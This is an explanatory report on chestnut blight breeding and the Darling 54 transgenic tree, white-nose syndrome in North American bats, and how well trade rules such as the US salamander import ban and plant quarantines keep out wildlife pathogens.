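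Genomic selection tries to solve this problem by predicting from a seedling's DNA whether it will be resistant, without waiting years for it to grow and fall ill. To make these predictions, researchers first measure resistance in many trees and look for DNA differences that go with it. The 2026 study searched for such differences in 3,365 hybrids, according to Sachdev's *Genomic studies offer new hope for restoring the dwindling American chestnut*. Its simulations and infection experiments suggest that breeders can make large gains with trees that average 70% to 85% American ancestry.

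Jared Westbrook, who led the study, expects the next generation to have twice the average blight resistance of the current trees and to be about 75% American, according to Virginia Tech (2026). Large quantities of seed should follow in the next decade. Only long field trials can show whether that is enough resistance for the trees to survive for a century in a wild forest. The method also leaves more Chinese ancestry than three backcrosses would, which may affect the trees' height and ability to compete with other species. But many of the hybrids have inherited the resistance to root rot that any chestnut planted in the South will need.

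### The wheat gene and the mislabelled tree

Genetic engineers have taken a different approach, which keeps almost the entire American chestnut genome. Researchers at the State University of New York's College of Environmental Science and Forestry (SUNY ESF) added a wheat gene for oxalate oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down oxalic acid, the main chemical the fungus uses to attack the tree. The enzyme does not kill the fungus, so the aim is tolerance more than resistance. If a tree with one copy of the gene breeds with a wild chestnut, about half of the seedlings should inherit it. Breeders could then combine the gene with the genetic variety that survives in wild sprouts. The gene is not designed to protect against root rot.

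In January 2020, SUNY ESF asked the government to deregulate Darling 58, a chestnut line with an added wheat gene. In 2023, the trees under study turned out to be Darling 54, a line with the same gene in a different place in its genome. Researchers had been studying the wrong line for six years, according to the Canadian Biotechnology Action Network (2025), which opposes the tree. The American Chestnut Foundation, until then a partner in the research, reported that the trees had performance problems and ended its work on them in December 2023. SUNY ESF submitted a corrected petition in 2024.

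Supporters and opponents of Darling 54 still disagree about how well it withstands blight. Andrew Newhouse, who directs the SUNY ESF project, says in *USDA Approval Advances Efforts to Restore the American Chestnut* (SUNY ESF, 2026) that the Darling trees tolerate blight better than any other fully American chestnuts his team has tested. In *USDA Approves Defective GMO Tree for Release into Wild Forests*, Taylor, Petermann and Lee (2026) of the campaign group Global Justice Ecology Project list a deleted gene, high mortality and loss of blight resistance. Both accounts could be partly right, because wild American chestnuts have so little resistance that a tree could easily do better than they do and still die young. The Canadian Chestnut Council (2025) also opposed the release, so the objections don't come only from groups that campaign against genetic engineering.

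On 27 August 2026 the US Department of Agriculture deregulated Darling 54 because it judged the tree unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than an unmodified chestnut (APHIS, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026). The decision is therefore little evidence of whether the tree will thrive in a forest. Newhouse describes the decision as the first such approval for a forest tree.

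SUNY ESF still cannot distribute the Darling trees to the public until the Environmental Protection Agency completes its own review, which was pending in late September 2026. SUNY ESF says the trees are not a solution on their own and will need further improvement.

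## Has white-nose syndrome brought any bat species near extinction?

White-nose syndrome has brought the northern long-eared bat close to extinction, but it has not wiped out any bat species. The northern long-eared bat has almost vanished from the caves and mines where biologists count hibernating bats. The little brown bat still lives in the northeastern United States and is increasing in some places, although researchers feared in 2010 that it could disappear from the region by 2026.

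### How the fungus kills a hibernating bat

*Pseudogymnoascus destructans* grows at 1 to 20 °C and fastest at 12 to 16 °C, so it cannot grow on a warm, active mammal. But a hibernating bat spends two to three weeks at a time in torpor, a dormant state in which its body cools almost to the temperature of the cave and its immune defences largely shut down. Between these spells it warms to about 37 °C for one to three hours.

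*The skin I live in* (Isidoro-Ayza, Lorch and Klein, 2024) describes how the infection develops. Spores germinate in the dead outer layer of the wing skin. Fungal threads then enter living cells, at first without killing them. Growth stops whenever the bat warms up, but spores inside the cells survive and germinate once the bat cools again. Eventually, dense clusters of threads destroy patches of skin.

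The wing skin accounts for 99% of the water a hibernating bat loses, so this damage dries the animal out. The bat also loses sodium, and its blood becomes more acidic. These changes, perhaps together with immune signals, make it wake more often. Each time, it burns fat to warm up, and it has few insects to eat until spring.

A few extra arousals can be fatal. Suppose arousals normally use 80% of a bat's winter fat and torpor uses the other 20%. A bat that wakes twice as often then needs

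0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8 times

as much fat as usual, and will probably starve. Some bats that reach spring die anyway, because their immune systems restart and react so violently to the fungus that they destroy more skin.

### Proving the cause

In 2011 some researchers still suspected that the fungus infected only bats already weakened by something else. Fungal infections in mammals often follow an immune problem, and *Pan-European Distribution of White-Nose Syndrome Fungus* had reported that European bats carried this fungus without mass deaths.

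Lorch, Meteyer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental infection of bats with Geomyces destructans causes white-nose syndrome*, tested whether the fungus causes the disease in healthy little brown bats from Wisconsin, about 1,000 kilometres beyond the disease's known range. (*Geomyces* is the fungus's former genus name.) The researchers kept the bats in dark refrigerators at about 6.5 °C for 102 days and then examined their skin under a microscope.

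| Group | Bats | Bats with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with spores from a pure culture put on their skin | 29 | 29 |
| Healthy, housed with sick bats | 18 | 16 |
| Healthy, caged 1.3 cm from infected bats | 36 | 0 |
| Healthy, treated with spore-free liquid | 34 | 0 |
| Already sick, from New York | 25 | 25 |

The team then completed Koch's postulates by growing live fungus from the diseased skin. The bats whose organs they examined had no other illness that could have made them vulnerable.

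The experiment showed that the fungus causes the disease but did not show that it kills bats. The newly infected bats survived as well as the healthy ones, though all 25 bats from New York died. Lorch and colleagues argued that the trial was too short, because mass deaths in the wild begin about 120 days into hibernation.

*Inoculation of bats with European Geomyces destructans supports the novel pathogen hypothesis* (Warnecke, Turner and colleagues, 2012) traced deaths among infected bats to changes in how often they woke. For *Environmental transmission of Pseudogymnoascus destructans to hibernating little brown bats*, researchers moved healthy Wisconsin bats into two contaminated Vermont sites from which they had excluded the local bats. After 14 weeks they confirmed deaths from the disease at both sites, so the bats had caught a fatal infection from the sites themselves.

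### From Ukraine to New York

The fungus has lived in Europe for at least a century. *White-Nose Syndrome Fungus in a 1918 Bat Specimen from France* (Campana, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports it in a museum bat. Warnecke and colleagues' experiment also showed that European samples of the fungus can kill American bats, so the disease's different effects on the two continents probably come mostly from differences in the bats and their surroundings.

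Fischer, Dumville and colleagues (2025), in *Two distinct host-specialized fungal species cause white-nose disease in bats*, compared 18 variable stretches of DNA in 5,479 fungal samples from 27 countries. The samples fell into two groups that share many caves but show no sign of exchanging genes, so the team concluded that they are separate species. One grows mainly on mouse-eared bats and apparently does not infect Daubenton's bat, which is a host of the other species.

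All 33 North American samples belonged to the first species, and their closest relatives came from Podillia, a region of western Ukraine. Two statistical methods placed the source within the same 9-kilometre radius there. When the team tested one of these methods on samples of known origin, it picked the exact site for 64% of those from the first species, compared with 0.55% when they shuffled the site names. Because the American samples are clones of one another, they count as one match rather than 33, but that match is very strong.

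It is less certain how the fungus crossed the Atlantic. Podillia has some of the world's longest caves, and foreign cavers began visiting after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Some came from upstate New York, where the disease first appeared. Fischer and colleagues also grew the fungus from caving suits and harnesses. A caver is therefore the most likely carrier, although nobody can identify the trip. An earlier genetic study dated the split between the American fungus and European samples to about 100 years ago, according to *Breaching Pathogeographic Barriers by the Bat White-Nose Fungus* (Rhodes and Fisher, 2018). As with the frog fungus Bd, the split could have happened long before the fungus spread abroad.

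A second introduction could still do harm, because the other fungal species might infect American bats that have so far escaped, or set back those that are recovering. North America also has only one of the fungus's two mating types. If the second type arrived, the fungus could reproduce sexually and produce more varied strains, some of them possibly deadlier.

### Across the continent

Biologists first recorded white-nose syndrome in February 2006 at Howe Cave, near Albany. Within about four years it had spread more than 1,200 kilometres. Bats probably carry spores between caves in autumn, when they gather to mate and some visit several sites. The fungus moves much less in Europe, perhaps because new arrivals struggle to establish themselves where other strains already live, whereas American caves had no existing strains to compete with.

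*Host, Pathogen, and Environmental Characteristics Predict White-Nose Syndrome Mortality* (Johnson, Reeder and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that white-nose syndrome had killed at least 5.7 million bats by 2012. *First Detection of Bat White-Nose Syndrome in Western North America* (Lorch, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) reports that the disease was found in Washington State in 2016, far ahead of the main front. People may have carried the fungus there, since Fischer and colleagues note that human activity has moved it between the east and west of the continent.

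By 2024 biologists had confirmed white-nose syndrome in 40 US states and nine Canadian provinces. The fungus was first detected in Glacier and Yellowstone national parks in October 2026 (Moosetrack Megan, 2026, *Fungus linked to deadly bat disease detected in Glacier, Yellowstone national parks*). Patterson describes weak bats on the floor of a cave in Jasper National Park, Alberta (2026, *Parks Canada working to curb spread of deadly white-nose syndrome*). Crews in Alberta are spreading a mixture of bacteria in caves to protect the bats. Some bacteria that live on bat skin slow the fungus in the laboratory and on live bats.

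Biologists will find it harder to measure losses in the West, where most bats do not gather in large underground colonies that people can count.

### The forecast of 2010

Frick, Pollock and colleagues (2010), in *An Emerging Disease Causes Regional Population Collapse*, tried to predict what would happen to little brown bats in the northeastern United States. They had up to 30 years of winter counts from 22 sites and 16 years of mark-and-recapture data from a summer colony. Before white-nose syndrome arrived, the winter colonies grew by an average of 7% a year. Afterward, they shrank by an average of 85% in the first year, 62% in the second and 45% in the third.

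The team simulated a population of 6.5 million bats 1,000 times. They counted it as extinct in the region once it fell below 650, because the remaining bats might fail to find mates or die out by chance. If losses stayed at 45% a year, the chance of regional extinction within 16 years was 99%.

A rough calculation shows why. If the disease had struck every colony at once, the share left after three years would have been

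0.15 × 0.38 × 0.55 = 3.1%,

or about 200,000 bats. Shrinking by 45% a year, these would have fallen to 650 in just under ten more years. The forecast was a little longer because the disease had not yet reached every colony.

The 99% figure came from one of several scenarios. If annual losses eased to 10%, extinction was still more than 90% likely within 65 years. In the mildest scenario, the losses faded after 16 years, but the population still fell below 65,000. Frick and colleagues found little sign that colonies declined more slowly as they shrank, so they had no reason to expect rarity to protect the bats. Declines did seem to ease the longer a colony had been infected, but the team had only three years of data.

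### Losses by species

The best measurements come from Cheng, Reichard and colleagues (2021), in *The scope and severity of white-nose syndrome on hibernating bats*. They combined winter counts made between 1995 and 2018 in 27 states and two provinces, using more than 200 sites that the fungus had reached. For each of five species, they compared counts from before the fungus arrived with counts from five to seven years after its detection.

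| Species | Fall in winter counts (95% interval) | Share of range with the disease | US federal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern long-eared bat | 100% (97–100%) | 79% | Endangered |
| Little brown bat | 98% (96–100%) | 36% | Under review in 2021 |
| Tricolored bat | 93% (90–100%) | 59% | Proposed as endangered |
| Indiana bat | 28% or 84%, depending on the model | 93% | Endangered since the 1970s |
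| Big brown bat | 35% (13–54%) | 32% | Not listed |

Canada has listed the first three species as endangered since 2014. In the United States, the Fish and Wildlife Service moved the northern long-eared bat from threatened to endangered (Vermont Public, *A bat has been listed as endangered as its population dwindles*, 2022). The US Geological Survey's 2025 review, *White-Nose Syndrome and Bat Health*, describes the proposal to list the tricolored bat.

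These percentages describe a typical infected colony, which can differ greatly from the whole species. If nine colonies of 100 bats each fall to 10 and a tenth colony of 20,000 stays the same, the typical colony has lost 90% of its bats, but the total has fallen by only 4%. The two figures for the Indiana bat differ for a similar reason. Most of its small colonies declined steeply, while a few with tens of thousands of bats did much better. Cheng and colleagues preferred the lower figure.

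The disease had also not yet reached every part of each range. If bats were spread evenly, the little brown bat's total loss would have been about

0.36 × 0.98 = 35%.

The same calculation gives a loss of 55% for the tricolored bat and 79% for the northern long-eared bat. The real losses are probably higher, because the disease has since spread and, at least for the northern long-eared bat, most known winter colonies were already within the disease's range.

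The 100% figure for the northern long-eared bat is rounded, and some survive. Surveyors once found the species at 98% of its sites but later found it at 21%, and most of these had fewer than ten bats. Three caves in Maine that used to hold 60 to 100 northern long-eared bats had none in the winter of 2019–20, although surveyors still found some in summer. *Relative activity of three bat species Impacted by white-nose syndrome* (2026) describes the species as still declining.

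Winter counts of northern long-eared bats are uncertain, mainly because some of the bats may spend the winter outside the monitored caves. They stay active in winter in some coastal areas, which could be a refuge from the disease. Biologists also did not choose the monitored caves at random. The counts therefore probably underestimate the population, but nobody knows by how much.

### Little brown bats since the forecast

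The 16 years have passed, and the worst scenario did not happen. A cave in Dorset, Vermont, held between 70,000 and 90,000 bats in 2023, according to PBS's *Little brown bats provide glimmer of hope against a species threatening fungus*. If most of these are little brown bats, this one cave has over 100 times Frick and colleagues' extinction threshold for the whole region. It probably has more than the 65,000 they predicted for the region in their mildest scenario.

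That scenario was nevertheless close to what happened in a typical colony. Its yearly rates would leave about 1.2% of the bats six years after infection, and Cheng and colleagues measured about 2%. The forecast of near-certain extinction was wrong mainly because it assumed third-year losses would continue.

Recent reports mostly describe a slow recovery. The little brown bat is making a comeback in Pennsylvania, according to *Public gets to see big brown bats up close* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026). *Nova Scotia's endangered bats slowly rebounding after population decline* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports gradual population growth in Nova Scotia, while The Weather Network's *N.B. devastated bat world offers cause for a bit of optimism* (2026) describes only small signs of recovery in New Brunswick.

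In Wisconsin, bat numbers fell in 2026 after years of large increases, according to Vernon Reporter's *Wisconsin DNR announces 2026 Great Wisconsin Bat Count results*. The state's wildlife agency suggested that cool nights had limited the bats' food and that some summer roosts were nearly full. Both explanations are plausible, and one poor year is weak evidence of a new decline.

Even a steady recovery will take decades, because a female little brown bat has only one pup a year and 30% to 40% of pups die in their first year. At the 7% annual growth that Frick and colleagues found before the disease, a colony reduced to 2% of its former size would need

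ln(50) / ln(1.07) ≈ 58 years

to recover fully. At 20% a year, the fastest growth at any of their sites, it would need about 21 years.

There is less evidence that the other species are recovering. In July 2026 biologists in North Carolina caught an Indiana bat for the first time in over a decade, as Myers (2026) reports in *Endangered bat species caught in North Carolina for the first time*. The capture shows that the species is still present there, but not that its population is growing.

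### Why some colonies persist

Cold roosts are one likely reason some colonies have survived. The fungus grows best at 12 to 16 °C, and bats that hibernate in cooler places carry less of it and die less often. At the Tippy Dam spillway in Michigan, little brown bats did not decline after the fungus arrived. A colony can therefore persist because of where it hibernates, even if its bats are no more resistant than others.

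Larger fat reserves could also help explain why some colonies survive. In the earlier example, a bat that wakes 25% more often than normal needs 20% more fat for the winter, so it would survive only if it started with that much extra. Surviving colonies might have better feeding grounds, or the disease might have killed the bats that tended to store too little fat.

Surviving populations also show signs of genetic change. Isidoro-Ayza and colleagues cite a study that compared little brown bats from before the epidemic with bats from surviving populations. It found evidence of selection on genes for skin regeneration and wound healing, which fits what researchers know about how the disease kills. But survivors' immune genes respond to the fungus much as those of unexposed bats do, so there is no clear sign of a better immune defence.

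Infection may also spread less in smaller colonies, because each bat touches fewer others. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, since bats can pick up the fungus from the cave itself and the Dorset colony is still very large.

Researchers could separate these explanations by infecting bats from surviving and unexposed colonies at the same temperature and with the same fat reserves. If the bats from surviving colonies still did better, inherited defences would be the likely cause. If the difference disappeared, protecting cold roosts and autumn feeding grounds would matter more.

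### Insecticides and infant deaths

The loss of bats may have harmed people too. Bats eat crop pests, and the economist Eyal Frank argued in a 2024 study in *Science* that farmers used more insecticide after bats declined, and that more infants died as a result. The journalist Liz Kimbrough reports that Frank found insecticide use rose 31% and infant mortality rose nearly 8% in affected counties. ScienceAlert puts the total at about 1,334 extra infant deaths.

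Frank compared counties that the disease had reached with counties that it had not. Suppose insecticide use rose from 100 to 135 units in affected counties and from 100 to 104 in the others. The estimated effect would be 35 − 4 = 31 units, because use in the affected counties would probably have risen by about 4 units anyway. The disease reached different counties in different years, so Frank could repeat this comparison many times. Another cause could explain the results only if it had spread across the country along the same route at about the same time.

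He also tested several other explanations, including changes in crops, economic conditions and drug-related deaths, and none accounted for the results. Infant mortality did not rise in unaffected counties, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

This is good evidence that something connected with the disease's arrival raised insecticide use. The link to infant deaths is less certain, because a comparison of counties cannot show whether the infants who died had been exposed to the extra insecticide. The effect is also small, which makes it hard to isolate. If six in every 1,000 infants would normally die, an 8% increase means about one more death per 2,000 births. Measuring insecticide in drinking water or mothers' blood would test the link more directly, as would a recovery of the bats, after which insecticide use and infant mortality should fall in the same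 counties.

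## Can trade rules keep out the next pathogen?

Trade rules can make a pathogen less likely to arrive and can probably delay it, but they work poorly against pathogens that nobody has identified yet. The main test of a ban imposed before a pathogen arrives involves Bsal, the chytrid fungus that attacks salamanders, which has been in Europe for about two decades. The United States banned imports of many salamanders in 2016, and nobody had found Bsal there by July 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the ban worked.

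### The salamander fungus in Europe

Fire salamanders began dying in a Dutch forest in about 2010. Tests for the frog fungus Bd were negative. In *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans sp. nov. causes lethal chytridiomycosis in amphibians* (2013), Martel and colleagues reported that the population had fallen to about 4% of its former size. They grew a new fungus from the skin of affected animals, and it quickly killed healthy fire salamanders in the laboratory. In *Expanding Distribution of Lethal Amphibian Fungus Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in Europe* (2016), Spitzen-van der Sluijs, Martel and colleagues reported that the population's total decline had reached 99.9% within seven years.

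Martel and colleagues then exposed 35 amphibian species to the fungus (*Recent introduction of a chytrid fungus endangers Western Palearctic salamanders*, 2014). None of the frogs and toads became infected. The team infected 44 salamanders and newts from Europe and neighbouring regions, and 41 died. Some Asian species survived. The team also found traces of the fungus in an Asian museum specimen more than 150 years old, and detected it in Vietnamese newts in the pet trade. The pattern is much like that of Bd, with an Asian origin, tolerant hosts there and a trade in live animals.

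In *Drivers of salamander extirpation mediated by Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* (2017), a two-year field study of a fire salamander population in Belgium, Stegen and colleagues showed why infected populations do not recover. The population lost about 90% of its animals within six months of the first signs of infection, and less than 1% remained after two years. Infection gave survivors no protection against reinfection. The fungus produces swimming spores, as Bd does, but also tough-walled, floating spores that stayed infectious in pond water for a month.

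Stegen and colleagues also overturned the reassuring result for frogs and toads. *Risk of survival, establishment and spread of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal)*, a European Union (EU) risk assessment, reports that toads in Stegen's experiments passed the fungus to salamanders. Bsal therefore has a reservoir in hardier species and can also survive outside a host, so becoming rarer does little to protect a salamander population.

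*Inconsistent Strategies to Mitigate the Effects of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans, Europe* (Böning, Lötters and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 130 known outbreaks in the wild, affecting at least six native species in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. It estimates that the fungus spreads by 5 to 16 kilometres a year without human help. The Spanish outbreak of 2018, described in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans Threat to the Iberian Urodele Hotspot* (Bosch, Martel and colleagues, 2021), was roughly 1,000 kilometres from the others. Even at 16 kilometres a year, the fungus would have needed about 60 years to get there, so people almost certainly carried it.

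Private collections are a likely source. After Bsal turned up in captive amphibians in Britain in 2015, Fitzpatrick, Pasmans and colleagues traced the owners' contacts across Western Europe and found infected salamanders or newts in seven of the 11 linked collections they tested (*Epidemiological tracing of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans identifies widespread infection and associated mortalities*, 2018). They chose these collections for their links to a known case, so seven in 11 is not the infection rate among collections in general.

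It is unclear how much damage the fungus will do. *Alpine salamanders at risk*, a 2024 study, cites a forecast that 30 of Europe's 40 salamander and newt species face a high risk of at least local extinction by 2030. Known outbreaks cover a much smaller area than such forecasts implied. Böning and colleagues think surveys are missing many cases, which is plausible because most testing takes place in the four countries already affected. But the forecasts may also have overestimated how easily the fungus spreads.

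### Bans on salamanders

Before 2016, Americans imported more than 100,000 newts a year belonging to two Asian groups suspected of carrying the fungus Bsal. *Spatial variation in risk and consequence of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans introduction*, a government risk assessment, therefore concluded that the fungus was likely to arrive unless somebody acted to prevent it.

The Lacey Act lets the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service ban imports of "injurious" wild animals. In January 2016 the Service listed 20 genera, containing 201 species, under the act and gave importers 15 days' notice. It listed a whole genus if researchers had shown that at least one member could carry Bsal and had no conclusive evidence that other members could not. Zoos and scientists could still apply for import permits.

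Nine years later the agency made this interim rule final and added 16 more genera (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Injurious Wildlife Species; Listing Salamanders Due to Risk of Salamander Chytrid Fungus*, 2025). The United States Association of Reptile Keepers counts about 164 species in the added genera (*ALERT*, 2025). *Ban on Importation and Interstate Transport of 36 Genera of Salamanders*, the agency's September 2025 bulletin, lists all 36.

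Canada went further in 2017 and banned imports of every salamander and newt species, alive or dead. Its ban is more cautious because it includes species that nobody has tested. The American agency considered this approach but concluded that it could not list a genus without evidence that a member carries the fungus.

The EU relies mainly on animal health law. Since April 2021, Bsal has been one of 64 diseases listed in its Animal Health Law, and the only one listed for wildlife conservation. Member states must look for the fungus and prevent its spread. Böning and colleagues found little enforcement and almost no action at infected sites in the wild. One exception was Spain, where a rigorous response contained the outbreak at least temporarily.

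The surveillance also seems poorly targeted. By 2025, European researchers had tested 46,578 samples from wild amphibians but only 4,940 from captive ones, although captive animals are a major route of spread. Money is also part of the problem, as the EU spent about €900,000 on controlling Bsal between 2014 and 2023, compared with about €215 million on African swine fever, which kills pigs. Swine fever does far more economic damage, so equal spending would make little sense, but the comparison shows that a legal listing achieves little by itself.

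### What the American ban leaves out

The Lacey Act covers animals but not the microbes they carry, so the Fish and Wildlife Service can't ban contaminated water, soil or packing material, even though Bsal can survive in them. Other agencies can regulate wildlife pathogens, but only those that threaten farming or human health.

A federal appeals court narrowed the ban further in 2017. The 2016 rule had also prohibited moving listed salamanders between states, but the court held that the law does not forbid transport among the 49 continental states. Even if Bsal got into the country, dealers could legally ship listed species from California to Tennessee, unless state law or a permit stopped them.

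The largest gap is that the import list includes no frogs. *Broad host susceptibility of North American amphibian species to Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* describes experiments on 35 North American species. The fungus infected 74% of the species and killed animals in 35% of the species tested, and both frogs and salamanders fell ill. The researchers predicted that the United States could lose more than 80 salamander species. *Host density and habitat structure influence host contact rates*, a study of how the fungus spreads between newts, reports that frogs and toads make up about 94% of the country's international amphibian trade.

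How dangerous this gap is depends mostly on the frog genus *Rana*. Between 2016 and 2021 Americans imported an average of 2.4 million live amphibians a year from genera with at least one known carrier, and more than 96% of them were *Rana*. Most came from Taiwan, where wild amphibians carry Bsal. But early tests suggest that the American bullfrog, one of the most heavily traded species, may resist this fungus. A thorough study of bullfrogs would therefore do more to establish how dangerous the gap is than tests of a dozen rarely traded species.

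### Did the ban keep Bsal out?

The ban clearly reduced the trade it targeted. US import records show that imports of the listed genera had averaged about 255,000 live animals a year. They fell to 1,058 in 2016 and stayed below 200 a year from 2017 to 2021, nearly all for research. Imports had been falling before the ban, but they dropped abruptly when it began, while imports of unlisted amphibians rose. The records leave out smuggled and deliberately mislabelled animals.

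It is harder to tell whether the ban prevented an epidemic. The evidence that Bsal is absent is fairly good. Böning and colleagues report that American researchers have tested more than 100,000 samples from wild amphibians. In one survey the government tested 11,189 samples from 594 sites in 35 states and found no Bsal. *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans not detected in U.S. survey of pet salamanders* found none in captive animals either. Biologists who looked for the fungus in Massachusetts after somebody apparently released a pet salamander there also found none (*No detection of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans after non-native salamander putative pet release* (2025)). A small outbreak in an unsurveyed area could still have gone unnoticed.

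But Bsal also seems to have been absent before the ban, when imports were hundreds of times larger. Suppose that the old trade carried a 10% chance each year of starting an outbreak. The chance of getting through ten years without one, and without any ban, would be

0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

The record before the ban also limits how high the annual risk could have been. Import records begin in 1999, and there was no known outbreak in the 17 years of trade between then and the ban. At an annual risk of 16%, the chance of this would have been only about 5% (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05), so a much higher risk is unlikely. Even at 16%, the country would have had a 17% chance of staying free of Bsal for the next ten years by luck alone (0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17).

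This calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk may have been rising as the fungus spread among European collections. A broadly similar pet trade did bring the fungus to Europe, which is another reason to take the danger seriously. The ban probably lowered the risk a good deal by removing the most obvious carriers, but we can't tell by how much from ten years without a known introduction.

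A voluntary measure that began shortly before the ban may also have helped. In November 2015 the main pet industry group asked importers to stop bringing in two kinds of Asian newt. According to the Fish and Wildlife Service, importers still brought in 539 of one kind, the Oriental fire-bellied newt, in six shipments. All but 39 of the animals arrived before the legal ban took effect. The 2016 rule did not cover the other kind, yet nobody imported any from then until the end of 2020, so the voluntary request seems to have had some effect on its own.

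### Diseases that came with plants and timber

Foresters have worked with trade rules for much longer than salamander biologists have, and have learned mostly from failures such as the import of chestnut blight. Pathogens arrive by different routes, and the differences affect how each route can be controlled.

Dutch elm disease travels in timber. Its fungus blocks the vessels that carry water up the tree, and bark beetles spread it from elm to elm. Brasier and Gibbs showed in *Origin of the Dutch elm disease epidemic in Britain* (1973) that an aggressive form reached Britain in the 1960s on elm logs from Canada. The logs still had their bark, where the beetles breed. More than 25 million British elms died in the following decades.

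Sudden oak death shows how quickly nurseries can spread a disease within a country. Its cause, *Phytophthora ramorum*, is a relative of the organism that causes root rot in chestnuts. It has killed tens of millions of trees in California and Oregon, most of them tanoaks. It also infects garden shrubs such as camellias and rhododendrons, usually without killing them. In 2004 inspectors discovered that a large Californian nursery had been shipping infected camellias across the country, and that year they found the disease at more than 170 sites in 21 states. It has not caused comparable epidemics in eastern forests, perhaps because inspectors destroyed infected stock or because conditions there suit it less.

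In early 2012, inspectors found ash dieback at an English nursery, on saplings from the Netherlands. Britain banned ash imports that October, but by then the fungus that causes the disease was also in woodland in eastern England, where the wind had probably blown spores from the continent. Most of Britain's ash trees will probably die. *The £15 billion cost of ash dieback in Britain* (Hill and colleagues, 2019) includes in that figure the cost of felling dangerous trees and the loss of benefits such as cleaner air. An earlier ban would have delayed the disease in places that windblown spores had not reached, but it could not have kept Britain free of it.

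Myrtle rust, a South American fungus that attacks the young leaves of eucalypts and their relatives, turned up in 2010 at a plant grower's property north of Sydney. Nobody knows how it crossed the ocean. Within two years infected nursery plants had helped carry it to Victoria. Fensham and Radford-Smith (2021), in *Unprecedented extinction of tree species by fungal disease*, expect 16 Australian species to die out in the wild within a generation unless people intervene. New Zealand has some of the world's strictest plant import rules, yet the rust arrived there in 2017, probably on the wind from Australia.

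Live plants are the most important of these routes. In *Live plant imports: the major pathway for forest insect and pathogen invasions of the US* (2012), Liebhold and colleagues concluded that nearly 70% of the damaging forest insects and pathogens established in the United States between 1860 and 2006 had most likely come on live plants. For many pests, they had to infer the route from the organism's biology because nobody saw it arrive. Live plants carry pests well because growers keep the plants alive and moist on the journey, then plant them outdoors near possible new hosts.

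### Inspection, quarantine and heat

Inspection at the border is the most familiar control and one of the weakest. Suppose that ten plants in a shipment of 1,000 are infected and an inspector examines 20. The chance that the sample contains any infected plant is about

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

An inspector would have to examine about 260 plants for a 95% chance of finding an infected one. Even then, a plant infected last week may look healthy, and a fungicide can hide the symptoms of an older infection without curing it.

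Liebhold and colleagues compared routine inspections of plant shipments with more thorough checks on randomly chosen ones. The thorough checks found pests in about 12% of shipments, and the team estimated that routine inspection missed 72% of the infested ones. At those rates, nearly 9% of all plant shipments would pass inspection carrying a pest (0.12 × 0.72). Many of these pests would already be common or do little harm, so the number of dangerous arrivals is much smaller.

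Quarantine gives symptoms time to appear. Australia and New Zealand require importers to grow many kinds of plants in closed facilities for months before release. This is slow and expensive, so it is more practical for a nursery that imports a few parent plants to propagate than for a shop that imports thousands for immediate sale. Quarantine fails if a plant can carry the pathogen indefinitely without symptoms.

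Governments can also refuse a plant altogether. The older approach allowed every plant except those on a list of known dangers, which put forests at risk while evidence about other plants was still being gathered. Since 2011 the United States has been able to hold back a type of plant until officials have assessed its risks, and in December 2019 the EU provisionally banned about 35 kinds of woody plant on the same principle.

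The best-measured rule covers wood packaging, such as crates and pallets, which can carry bark beetles and wood-boring insects. An international standard adopted in 2002, ISPM 15, requires exporters to remove the bark and then either fumigate the wood or heat its core to 56 °C for 30 minutes. Treated wood carries a stamp. Haack and colleagues (2014) found that infestation of wood packaging entering the United States fell by 36% to 52% after the country adopted the standard, leaving about one shipment in 1,000 infested.

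The effect is real but modest, and it concerns insects, so it is only indirect evidence about fungi. It may be smaller than proper treatment could achieve, because some exporters treat wood badly or use fraudulent stamps. The standard also does not cover live plants.

Halving the number of infested shipments doesn't halve the long-term chance of an invasion. If 1,000 infested shipments arrive each year and each has a 0.1% chance of starting an invasion, the country can expect one invasion a year. With 500 shipments it can expect one every two years. But over ten years, the chance of at least one is still above 99%:

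1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

The packaging standard has slowed invasions, but if trade doubles, that gain will disappear. Still, Leung and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the standard would bring the United States a net benefit of $11.7 billion by 2050, with costs exceeding benefits in the early years.

The best long-term evidence that border controls work against fungi comes from New Zealand. Sikes and colleagues (2018), in *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens*, reconstructed more than a century of fungal arrivals on plants there. New fungi arrived at an increasing rate as imports grew until about 1980, when the rate levelled off even though imports kept rising. Stricter controls are a likely reason, but another may be that the fungi that spread most easily had already arrived.

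### Why lists miss unknown pathogens

Lists of dangerous organisms can only include those that somebody has identified. For most of the diseases in this table, scientists named the pathogen years after people noticed its victims:

| Disease | First deaths or declines noticed | Pathogen described |
|---|---|---|
| Bd chytridiomycosis | 1970s | 1998–99 |
| Ash dieback | 1992, in Poland | 2006 |
| Sudden oak death | Mid-1990s, in California | 2001 |
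| White-nose syndrome | 2006 | 2009 |
| Bsal chytridiomycosis | About 2010 | 2013 |

The delay arises partly because a microbe that does little harm in its native region gives people there no reason to study it. Scientists usually notice it only after it reaches a host it kills. The pathogens most dangerous to a new region may therefore be among the least likely to appear on a list.

Misidentifying the pathogen can be just as harmful. In 2009 British nurseries asked their government to stop imports of ash because of the disease on the continent. Scientists then thought the cause was a form of a harmless fungus already living in Britain, so officials saw no legal basis for a ban. Later genetic work showed it was a separate species from East Asia. Britain did not ban imports until 2012.

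A recent salamander case shows that the problem remains. In November 2025 a private collector in the United States reported sick and dying fire salamanders and close relatives. Laboratories ruled out Bsal, Bd and ranavirus, another well-known amphibian pathogen. *Pathogen Alert* (2026), from the American amphibian and reptile conservation network PARC, reported in February that scientists still had not identified the cause. In affected collections, between 35% and 55% of the animals had died. Spotted salamanders and eastern newts, both native to North America, showed signs of illness after contact with contaminated soil and water.

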